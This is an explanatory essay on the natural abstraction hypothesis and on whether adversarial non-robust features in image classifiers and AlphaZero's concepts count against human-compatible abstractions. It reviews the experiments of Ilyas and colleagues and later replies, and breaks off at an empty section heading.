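# Non-robust features and superhuman game concepts as evidence against human-compatible abstractions

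## What does it mean to say that capable learners converge on concepts people can use?

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has compact summaries that many kinds of learner, including humans, converge on using. The idea comes from John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People often cite two bodies of evidence against it. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "dog" or "truck", rely partly on patterns that people cannot see. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, appears to use ideas that no human player had. Whether either finding counts against the hypothesis depends on which version of it is meant.

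### The hypothesis and its parts

The usual example is a gear, which consists of a vast number of atoms. A complete description would list every atom's position and velocity, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the angle through which the gear has turned. The motion of individual atoms has no predictable effect two gears away, because noise obscures it. The angle is an abstraction in the sense used in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), a low-dimensional summary that keeps whatever about a system is relevant to things far away in space or time and drops the rest. Alignment researchers care about such abstractions because people's goals concern trees, cars and other people rather than atoms, so an AI system that divided the world into the same things would be much easier to instruct and inspect.

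Callum McDougall (2021), in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, sets out three sub-claims:

- Abstractability: the information about a physical system that matters far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human-compatibility: these low-dimensional summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive architectures will come to use them.

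Some of the sub-claims can be true while others are false. In a follow-up to his 2021 post, Wentworth took a randomly wired statistical network, picked two far-apart regions of 110 nodes, and measured how much information linked them. The link had between 3 and 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports abstractability but has almost no bearing on human-compatibility, since nobody has everyday concepts for the parts of a random network. Similarly, convergence could hold among machines without human-compatibility if the machines all settled on summaries that people lack.

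The hypothesis is also vague about which learners it covers. Wentworth told a reader that he did not know the exact class, only that it had something to do with limited computation and with evolution, in a sense broad enough to include the step-by-step error correction that trains neural networks. A single unusual learner therefore cannot refute convergence. It is also unsettled how similar the learners' starting assumptions must be. McDougall limits the prediction to AI systems whose prior knowledge resembles ours. Wentworth replied that the data should outweigh the difference for an extremely wide range of starting assumptions.

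### Finding a concept inside a network

In the same exchange, Wentworth ruled out testing convergence by comparing systems' predictions. The hypothesis concerns how systems work internally, and two systems could make identical predictions while working quite differently inside. Testing it on a neural network therefore requires examining the network's internal activity, which researchers describe using a few recurring terms.

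A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The representation of an input at a layer is that layer's list of numbers. A feature is a function of the input that a network can compute and use, such as how furry an image is. A feature doesn't have to be something a person could compute or would notice.

A linear probe tests whether someone can read a concept off a representation. Suppose the concept is "the king is in check" and the representation is the list h₁, …, hₙ. A researcher collects positions, labels each one "check" or "no check", and fits weights so that the sum w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b is high for the first group and low for the second. If the same weights work on new positions, the information is present in a simple form, though the network may not use it. If they fail, the network may lack the concept or encode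 it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

A probe of this kind needs labels from people who already have the concept, so it can only detect familiar concepts.

### One set of abstractions or a small stock

In a comment under Wentworth's post, John Maxwell separated two hypotheses that the original wording conflated. The unique abstraction hypothesis is that each phenomenon has one natural summary, which people and machines will both reach. The useful abstraction hypothesis is that there are several good summaries, but few enough that a learner that searches widely will probably find ours. Maxwell believes only the second. He argued that people have nearly identical brains, yet different languages, cultures and academic fields produce different abstractions, and rival scientific schools describe the same phenomenon in different terms. He added that some ancient cultures had no concept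 of zero, which now seems very natural, and that people today may likewise lack a concept that a machine will find.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigation. The navigator imagines a third island off to one side of the route and tracks its position against the stars during the voyage. This island sometimes does not exist, so some Western anthropologists were mistaken when they took it for an emergency refuge. The navigators, in turn, had extreme difficulty with bird's-eye charts. McDougall treats differences between cultures as evidence against unique abstractions, but as much weaker evidence against useful ones, because navigators everywhere may have used their tools and aims to choose from the same set of abstractions available in the sea and sky.

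Wentworth holds that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. In his view, what a mind has seen and what it cares about affect which abstractions it learns, but not which ones exist. A mind may or may not have the concept of a tree, but no other natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to "tree". His main evidence is that people learn what a word means from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to search every conceivable way of grouping the world's particles.

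One reader doubted this, arguing that a small change in a system's values, senses or training should produce a small change in its concepts. Wentworth answered with the example of data points in six clumps. Different clustering methods will place the edges slightly differently, and some will find three clumps or two, but none will produce a result on a continuum between six and one. This is a fair answer where the data form distinct clumps, but a large part of the hypothesis's purpose was to establish whether the world is like that in the domains where machines outperform people.

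### Three readings of "human-compatible"

As McDougall words it, human-compatibility is a strong claim because it mentions everyday thought and language. Much of the disagreement over the evidence comes from people who have weaker claims in mind, and it helps to distinguish three of them.

On the existing-concepts reading, a capable learner has the concepts people already have and can name or define. A network would count against this reading if it performed a task at least as well as human experts but nobody could recover the experts' concepts for that task from its representations, even with methods more flexible than a linear probe. On a stricter form of the reading, the learner has these concepts and no others. A single well-documented unfamiliar concept would refute that form, and AlphaZero is the obvious place to look for one.

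On the usable-concepts reading, capable learners converge on concepts that a person can learn to recognise and apply, even if those concepts are unfamiliar and have no names yet. Wentworth defended roughly this position in a comment under McDougall's post. He wrote that people who have never met snow will probably have no concept of it, but will see at once that it is a thing if they are taken somewhere snowy. He expects much the same of AI, whose concepts should be ones a human is capable of using even when they are unfamiliar. He made an exception for systems running on "really huge hardware", which could use brute force to handle abstractions that cannot fit in a human brain.

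Snow is an easy case, since the newcomers share the senses and brains of the people who already have the word. The exception is more of a problem, because Wentworth gave no figure for how much hardware is too much, so a defender could use it to excuse any failure of teaching after the fact. "Fit in a brain" is also less clear than it sounds. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth gave the example of the DNA sequence typical of a kind of tree. Nobody can hold the sequence in mind, but people easily talk about it and reason about its properties. Being able to refer to a summary in this way is not enough to be able to apply it.

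Evidence against the usable-concepts reading has to come from attempts to teach people. Researchers would need to isolate a concept that a machine demonstrably relies on, teach it to capable people with good examples, feedback and enough time, and find that they still could not apply it. Such a concept would be alien rather than just unfamiliar. One failed attempt would be weak evidence, because the lessons may have been poor or the researchers may have isolated the wrong concept.

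On the weakest reading, capable learners may have alien concepts, but those concepts don't matter. A learner might carry thousands of small regularities that no person could master, while human-usable concepts account for nearly everything it does that anyone cares about. Refuting this reading would require showing that a concept is alien and that removing it makes the system play much worse or decide differently in cases with real stakes. How large the effect must be depends on the purpose. An auditor looking for rare and dangerous behaviour will count a smaller effect as important than someone who wants a rough account of how a program plays chess.

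### Natural latents

These readings all require examining particular machines. Wentworth has also tried to prove a general result about when one learner's concepts must be expressible in another's. The most developed version is in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). A latent is a variable that is not directly observed and that a model uses to explain the observed data. A natural latent meets two further conditions, which can be illustrated with a coin of unknown bias.

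Suppose someone flips a coin 1000 times and records the results as X₁, then flips it another 1000 times and records those as X₂. The two records are related, since 900 heads in X₁ would lead us to expect about 900 in X₂. The latent Λ is the coin's bias.

Mediation means that the latent explains all of the dependence between the two records. Given the bias, the first batch does not help predict the second. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

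Redundancy means that each record alone is enough to recover the latent. Wentworth and Lorell write this as H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is a small error. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so both batches give nearly the same estimate. The example uses batches because a single flip would reveal very little.

Many variables meet one condition but not the other. The coin's lean, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often, is redundant because either batch will nearly always reveal it. But it does not mediate. Someone who knew only that the coin leans towards heads would still learn a great deal about the second batch from seeing 900 heads in the first. The complete record of the first batch mediates trivially, but it is not redundant because nobody could reconstruct it from the second.

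The bias itself passes only approximately, because no finite number of flips determines its exact value. A looser definition requires only that the second batch add almost nothing about the latent once one has seen the first. A proof was announced that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind also exists, with a comparable error. The forum version of *Natural Latents* then withdrew that proof over what it called a fatal flaw. A new proof was announced about a year later.

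The theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about a pair of observables, which they divide up in the same way. It also assumes that each agent has a latent that mediates between the two observables, though the latents may otherwise differ in any way. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. In that case, anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out the value of hers.

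Suppose Alice's latent is natural, so that she can compute it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone and get the same answer. Once we fix the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so her two answers are independent too. Independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's. For the other direction, Bob is free to use either raw record, X₁ or X₂, as his latent. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, she must be able to compute her latent from either record, which is the redundancy condition.

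The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. If every bias of the coin is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen only one batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the lean of the other. The first step of the argument then implies that the bias determines the lean to within about 0.12 bits. An agent who thinks in terms of lean can therefore translate another agent's concept of bias into its own terms with very little loss. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two are effectively the same concept under different names.

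When applied to people and machines, the theorem gives some support to two of the readings above. If a human concept is a natural latent, anyone could in principle compute it from the internal variables of any machine that meets the assumptions, as the existing-concepts reading requires. Likewise, if a machine's concept is a natural latent, it is a function of whatever people use to explain the same observations. This only partly supports the usable-concepts reading, because the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function can be, and a person might never learn it.

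Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one exists only when the two observables are independent given some quantity that each of them determines with certainty. Wentworth and Lorell expect, but do not prove, that learners will adopt natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so a system that has to make its predictions through a channel of limited capacity should tend towards it.

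The assumption of equal predictions matters most for the evidence against the hypothesis. AlphaZero judges chess positions better than any person, so its predictions about who will win differ from those of its human students. An image classifier that responds to non-robust features predicts labels from patterns too faint for its users to see. The theorem offers no guarantee in either case, so whether these systems learn concepts people can use has to be tested by experiment.

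## What did the experiments on non-robust features show?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly to make a network misclassify it, though people see no difference. In an example from Mądry's lecture *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, a network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, then "airplane" with 99% confidence after someone adds a very faint pattern.

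An attacker with access to the network can calculate such a pattern using a procedure called projected gradient descent. The network's scores change smoothly with the pixel values, so the attacker can work out whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the score for "airplane". The attacker moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the score, recalculates and repeats, keeping the total change below a fixed limit.

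*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the tiny changes in adversarial examples alter patterns that do predict the label on ordinary images, and that networks use these patterns because they work, even though people cannot see them. Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as aberrations that should disappear as networks improve, caused by the huge number of dimensions in an image or by accidents of the training sample. If the paper is right, an accurate classifier has learned something true about images that its users have not, which is why people cite the paper against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

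### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues write f(x) for the value of a feature on an image x, and rescale it to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Suppose there are only two labels, y = +1 for "dog" and y = −1 for "cat". A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. When the two labels are equally common, the left-hand side is simply the correlation between the feature and the label, so its highest possible value is 1.

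A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

Here δ is the attacker's change to an image, which can differ for every image. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero but fails the robustness condition for every γ, including zero. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it count against the correct label.

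These definitions involve human eyesight only through the set of allowed changes, which researchers keep small enough that the altered image looks the same to people. Because invisible changes can reverse non-robust features, the paper infers that these features are incomprehensible to people. It does not include an experiment with human viewers.

A small example with two cues shows why a network would learn such features. It follows a model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Cue A is a single input value that equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

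Cue B is the average of 2,500 pixels, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging 2,500 of them leaves the mean at 0.1 times the label but divides the noise's standard deviation by 50, to 0.02, so the sign of the average is wrong only about 3 times in 10 million. To put Cue B on the same scale as Cue A, we divide it by its overall standard deviation, √(0.1² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.102. Its usefulness is 0.1/0.102, or about 0.98.

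If an attacker can shift every input value by up to 0.2, the usefulness of Cue A drops from 0.90 to 0.70, but its sign is still right 95% of the time. For Cue B, the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.2 away from the label, which is only a fifth of the pixel's noise. This moves the pixel's mean from 0.1 times the label to −0.1 times the label. The usefulness of Cue B falls to about −0.98, so it now points to the wrong label almost every time.

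Training for accuracy alone favours Cue B. When Cue A is right, it multiplies the odds of the correct label by 19. Cue B typically multiplies them by more than 10²¹, so the most accurate classifier hardly uses Cue A.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off holds for every classifier in this setting. If Cue A is right 95% of the time, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate on attacked ones, and more data does not help. Adversarial training instead trains the network on inputs that already contain the worst allowed change. In the example, this produces a classifier that relies on Cue A and is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

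### Removing non-robust features from the training data

Real images are not labeled with which of their features are robust, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to separate robust features from non-robust ones. They worked mostly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as "frog" and "truck".

They began with an adversarially trained network and its representation at the last layer before the output. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, without regard to its label. They then adjusted the pixels of this second image over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same representation as x, and stored the result under x's label. The features the robust network uses therefore still match the label. Any other feature should be left over from the randomly chosen image and carry no information about the label.

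They trained a new network on this "robustified" dataset in the ordinary way and tested it on unmodified test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10. The attack limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes to pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. If the changes are spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a limit of 0.5 allows each value to change by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

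| How the network was trained | No attack | Attack limit 0.25 | Attack limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified images correctly classified 48% of images under the weaker attack, compared with under 5% for a network trained on the originals. Only the data had changed, so neither the training method nor the network design automatically makes a network fragile. The control showed that not all processing of this kind confers robustness.

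The robustness is only partial. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network withstood attacks on 77% of the robustified images it had trained on, 62% of new robustified images and 48% of ordinary test images. Some of the drop in robustness therefore came from poor generalisation, and some from differences between robustified and ordinary images.

A replication also found that the protection weakens quickly as the attack gets stronger. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reached 84.5% accuracy on unmodified images with a robustified dataset. Accuracy fell to 42.2% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 3/255, and to 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6% accuracy. The robustified data support the claim that the training set contributes to fragility, but they do not isolate robust features cleanly.

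### Training on images with the wrong labels

Removing non-robust features makes a network less fragile, but this does not show that the features are useful by themselves. A network might be sensitive to patterns unrelated to the label on ordinary images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed their relabelling experiments to rule out this possibility.

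Ilyas and colleagues take a training image, such as a picture of a dog, and choose a different label for it, such as "cat". They make a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network classifies the picture as a cat, then store it with the new label. To a person, it is still obviously a dog and looks mislabeled. They do this for the whole training set, train a new network from scratch on the result, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

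If the adversarial changes only exploited a useless quirk of the first network, the new network would learn to associate that quirk with "cat" and fail on real cats, which do not have it. The new network can recognize real cats only if the changes contain patterns that also distinguish them from other things.

In one version of the dataset, each image's target label was random. In the other, the target was always the next label in the list, so every image in a category got the same wrong label. Besides CIFAR-10, the researchers used a restricted form of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with some of the original categories merged into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The table gives accuracy on unmodified test images.

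| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, deterministic labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. A network can therefore learn a good deal about real photographs from a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. The restricted ImageNet result is harder to interpret, because 118 of the 203 original categories used to build the dataset are dogs. If the test images follow the same proportions, a network that recognised dogs well and little else could score highly. But it could not do so just by learning that "dog" is the most common label, because "dog" is no longer the most common label under either relabelling scheme.

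The deterministic version matters because, with random labels, a network could still learn from a weak robust signal. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by 0.1. Random labels are initially uncorrelated with this feature, but nudging each image towards its assigned label creates a correlation of about 0.1, which a network could learn from. If every cat is instead labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the feature starts at −1 relative to the new labels and the nudge raises it only to −0.9, so it still points strongly away from the assigned label.

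A network that learned the visible shapes in the deterministic dataset would therefore match the training labels very well, but would give an ordinary photograph the next label in the list, whereas non-robust features would lead it to the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the trained network gave the correct label for 43.7% of unmodified images and the next label for 16.2%. So non-robust features had more influence on its answers, even though the visible shapes also predicted the training labels.

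When they built the deterministic dataset with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed. The new network gave the correct label for 5.8% of the images and the shifted label for 65.5%. Small changes aimed at a robust network evidently do not introduce strong non-robust features, so the new network learns from the shapes. This is good evidence that the original result came from the content of the changes rather than from the relabelling itself.

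The researchers also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs with a slightly different make-up, to check that the findings did not depend on the CIFAR-10 test images. The network trained on random labels scored 55%, and the one trained on deterministic labels scored 44%.

These experiments do not show whether robust or non-robust features matter more to an ordinary network. One reader of the paper argued that robust features must matter more, because a network limited to them loses much less accuracy than one limited to non-robust features. Andrew Ilyas replied that a network's performance with only robust features reveals little about what it uses when it has both. He added that the comparison depends on how large a change one allows, and he did not think the evidence justified a general ranking.

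The basic finding has held up. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels, almost identical to the original result, and 33.4% with deterministic labels, about ten points below the original. Researchers have disputed whether the features belong to the images or to the network that produced the changes, but not whether a new network can learn from them.

The effect also extends beyond everyday photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) applied random relabelling to five collections of medical images. Networks trained on the altered images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on a two-way pneumonia task, where guessing would give 50%. The images were only 32 pixels on a side, so the results may not carry over to the scans that doctors use.

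The same study measured the benefits and drawbacks of using non-robust features. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when the researchers degraded the test images with blurring, noise, compression and similar distortions, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%. Adversarial training improved accuracy on distorted images in four of the five collections. Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' losses to their reliance on non-robust features. If so, these features predict well only when the source and condition of the images stay much the same. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks outperform standard ones, and argues that non-robust features cause the standard networks' errors there.

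### Different networks learn similar features

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others, including networks with a different design. Shared non-robust features, learned from similar data, would explain this much better than defects unique to each network. In the two-cue example, any classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the 2,500 pixels, so the same shift will mislead all of them.

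Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five network architectures. They trained each on the deterministic dataset, which they had built using ResNet-50, a common image network. An architecture's accuracy on ordinary images indicates how readily it learns the non-robust features that ResNet-50 uses. The researchers also measured how often adversarial examples made for ResNet-50 caused errors in a normally trained network of each architecture.

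Architectures that learned more from the wrongly labelled images were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for ResNet-50. The same pattern appeared when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the intended wrong label.

This is evidence that networks converge on features people do not see, though by itself it does not settle whether people and networks share concepts. The evidence is also fairly limited, because it comes from only five architectures, all trained on the same images. When asked about transfer between different datasets, Andrew Ilyas said that the theory made no prediction about it and that he knew of no thorough study.

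The convergence also varied between architectures. A reader noticed that VGG, an older design, lay far behind the others in the plot of results. VGG was also known to work unusually well for redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting, and the reader wondered whether its features were closer to those of human vision. Engstrom and colleagues followed up and found that the first few layers of VGG are almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet. A network's design therefore seems to affect which features it learns, even without adversarial training.

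### A model with two clouds of points

To study the effect mathematically, Ilyas and colleagues replaced images with points drawn from two bell-shaped clouds. One cloud has its centre at μ and the label +1, and the other has its centre at −μ and the label −1. Both have the same spread, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. The most accurate rule for labelling a new point x is

predicted label = sign(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ).

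If the directions vary independently, Σ⁻¹ divides each one by its variance, so a direction in which the clouds are very thin gets a large weight even when their centres are close together.

Suppose there are two directions. In the wide one, the centre μ is at 1 and the variance is 1, so the weight is 1. In the thin one, the centre is at 0.1 and the variance is 0.0025, so the weight is 0.1/0.0025 = 40. A typical point from the positive cloud scores 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 5, of which 4 comes from the thin direction. Moving the point by 0.2 in the wide direction lowers its score only to 4.8, but the same move in the thin direction lowers it to −3 and changes the predicted label.

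Both moves are the same size under the attacker's limit, but relative to the spread of the data, the move in the thin direction is twenty times larger. The paper proves that this mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implied by the data causes the vulnerability in this model. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the clouds are equally wide in every direction.

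Adversarial training still finds the correct centres, but it treats the clouds as rounder than they are. The larger the attack limit, the less influence the thin direction has. The classifier loses some information that is valid on ordinary data, but its measure of similarity moves closer to the one the researchers chose. In the worst case over possible centres, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest also lies closer to the line joining the two centres. This may explain why Tsipras and colleagues found that the pixels with the most influence on a robust network's output form patterns that make more sense to people.

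Robustness does not always require a loss of accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give another example in which a classifier could separate two classes perfectly and robustly, but ordinary training produces a fragile boundary. The fragile feature is predictive, and the training objective does not discourage its use. The trade-off described by Tsipras and colleagues applies when the robust feature is an imperfect predictor, and it is hard to know in advance which case a real image dataset resembles.

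### The authors' conclusion

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. People decide that two images with slightly different pixels are the same, and they call it a mistake when a network classifies them differently.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that explanations of a network's decisions cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network depends on non-robust features. Some interpretability methods produce clearer explanations by favouring patterns that look sensible to a viewer. If the network also relies on non-robust features, such an explanation will leave out part of what determined the answer, while a complete one will include patterns that mean nothing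 to the viewer. The paper concludes that making networks robust and interpretable requires building "human priors", or assumptions about which features should count, into training.

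## Do non-robust features lie in the data or in the network?

The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues count against shared concepts only if non-robust features are real regularities that other good learners could also find. If they are quirks of particular networks, a classifier that responds to them has not detected anything in images that people have missed. Engstrom and colleagues describe the two possibilities as two worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit bugs, meaning that the attacker alters something the network gives weight to even though it does not help classify ordinary images. In World 2, the attacker alters features that do help. Both kinds of adversarial example can exist, and the team says it never meant to claim that all of them belong to World 2, or that the dataset alone causes them.

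### Traces of visible features in the relabelled images

The main evidence for World 2 is that a network trained on adversarial examples with the wrong labels can learn to classify real photographs. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on this result, along with replies. One comment examined the weak robust signal that an attack can add to images with random labels.

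Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could learn from this leakage. He trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 to withstand attacks and kept its ten features, each a weighted sum of pixel values. A new classifier, fitted to the images with random labels using only these features, scored 23.5% on ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing. The deep network of Ilyas and colleagues scored 63.3% after training on such images, so ten simple robust features are enough to reach about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. (Goh compares his result with 88%, but that matches the score for restricted ImageNet.) The true share could be larger, since a deep robust network would supply better features than a linear one.

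On the images with deterministic labels, the same method scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no sign of leakage. Engstrom and colleagues replied that concern about leakage was one of their main reasons for building that dataset, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the deep network's accuracy on it. Results that rest on random labels alone, including those of Mouton and colleagues on medical images, need more caution.

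In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) found a different problem, which lies in the definition itself. Suppose R is a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.9, while N is unrelated to R and the label, and an attacker can shift N by 2. The combination (R + N)/√2 has a usefulness of 0.9/√2, or about 0.64. Shifting N alone lowers this to about −0.78. The definition therefore counts the combination as useful and non-robust, even though its only predictive part, R, is robust.

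Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such cases but argued that their experiment rules them out as an explanation. With deterministic labels, an attack on the combination would flip only N. A new network would then link R to the wrong label and fail on ordinary images, but the new networks in the experiment did not fail.

### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

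In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that World 1 also exists. He trained eleven networks of the same design, which differed only in their random starting weights, and attacked one of them. His attack changes an image to push that network towards a wrong label while keeping the other ten on the correct label. The change should exploit peculiarities of the attacked network rather than the features that all eleven use.

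Nakkiran then repeated the deterministic relabelling experiment with these images. The table gives his CIFAR-10 results for two kinds of attack, one with a limit on the change to each pixel value and one with a limit on the total change. The middle columns show how often the attack produced the intended wrong label, and the last two show how a network trained on the altered images classified ordinary ones.

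| Attack | Attacked network fooled | New network fooled | Correct label after training | Shifted label after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, per-pixel limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, per-pixel limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, total limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, total limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples almost never fooled a new network. A network trained on them mostly gave the shifted label, as expected if it could learn only from the visible content. Crawford and colleagues later repeated the experiment and got 7.8% accuracy on the correct labels.

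The rows for standard attacks also qualify the original finding. Ilyas and colleagues' network gave the correct label far more often than the shifted one, but under Nakkiran's per-pixel limit the network gave the shifted label more often. In both cases the network learned something from non-robust features, but whether they influenced its answers more than the visible shapes did depended on how the researchers had changed the images.

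In a second experiment, Nakkiran showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern to learn. His images were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple classifier can tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker shifts every pixel by almost half the distance between black and white. Nakkiran trained a deep network until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. A shift about ninety times smaller than the simple classifier can withstand changed the network's classification of almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so it probably became fragile because memorising wrong labels made its output change abruptly between similar images.

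Engstrom and colleagues welcomed both results and said that neither contradicted their main claim, because fixing bugs will not remove all adversarial examples as long as some come from useful features. They also added Nakkiran's dataset to their earlier plot of five architectures, where it fell on the same trend line. The trend is that a new network can learn less from changes that fool other networks less.

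### Features that other kinds of training miss

All of these networks learned from labels. If non-robust features were as much a part of the world as ears and wheels, we might expect networks trained without labels to learn them too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three such training methods. In contrastive learning, a network sees two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, and learns to give them similar representations. In masked-image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches of a picture. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to a picture.

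Li and colleagues used the earlier recipe to build one dataset whose labels match only the robust features and another whose labels match only the non-robust ones. They trained a network on each dataset with each method, fitted a linear probe to its representation and measured the probe's accuracy on ordinary test images. The table gives the results on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, as a percentage of the same method's accuracy after training on unaltered images.

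| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88.0% | 64.5% |
| Diffusion | 86.1% | 14.1% |
| Contrastive | 77.5% | 7.4% |

The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where contrastive learning retained 79.1% of its usual accuracy with robust features and 43.3% with non-robust ones. The lowest figure for non-robust features under any method was 30.7%. Adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a network will associate it with a label.

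The comparison with a backdoor is not quite right, because a planted pattern would not help classify untouched photographs. A defender of Ilyas and colleagues can also question whether the test was fair. Li and colleagues put no limit on changes to the starting images when they built the robust dataset, so the visible content came to match the new label. For the non-robust dataset they capped the change at 0.5, which left the visible content of an unrelated picture in place. Training without labels does little to make a network represent a faint pattern when the image also contains a whole visible scene. The method may therefore have failed because the pattern is faint rather than because it is unreal. Engstrom and colleagues had already said that data can contain a useful feature that some kinds of network don't learn.

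The separation between training methods is also incomplete. Li and colleagues found that non-robust features extracted from a masked-image network were about as useful for training a contrastive network (21.7% accuracy) as for training another masked-image network (22.2%). Features from a contrastive network, however, were far more useful for contrastive training (60.0%) than for training with labels (18.7%). The drop in classification accuracy also depended on the attack. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while one that pushed an image's representation away from its original position lowered it to 33.2%.

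Later work on attacks supports the same conclusion. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports strong transfer from attacks built on networks trained without labels. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) studies systems built on image networks trained to match pictures with text. Some adversarial examples did more damage to a system when they were made with a different design of image network than when they were made with the system's own design. The paper attributes this to non-robust features that the networks share because of their common training.

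Even so, Li and colleagues' results bear on which features different kinds of learner converge on, because robust features remained useful under every method they tried and non-robust features much less so. When Mouton and colleagues tested the networks trained only on non-robust features on their degraded medical images, accuracy fell to barely above guessing in four of the five collections. By contrast, the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on relabelled photographs kept most of their accuracy on newly collected ones. Non-robust features seem to be real regularities of a dataset that often depend on how the images were produced.

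### Small pieces of larger patterns

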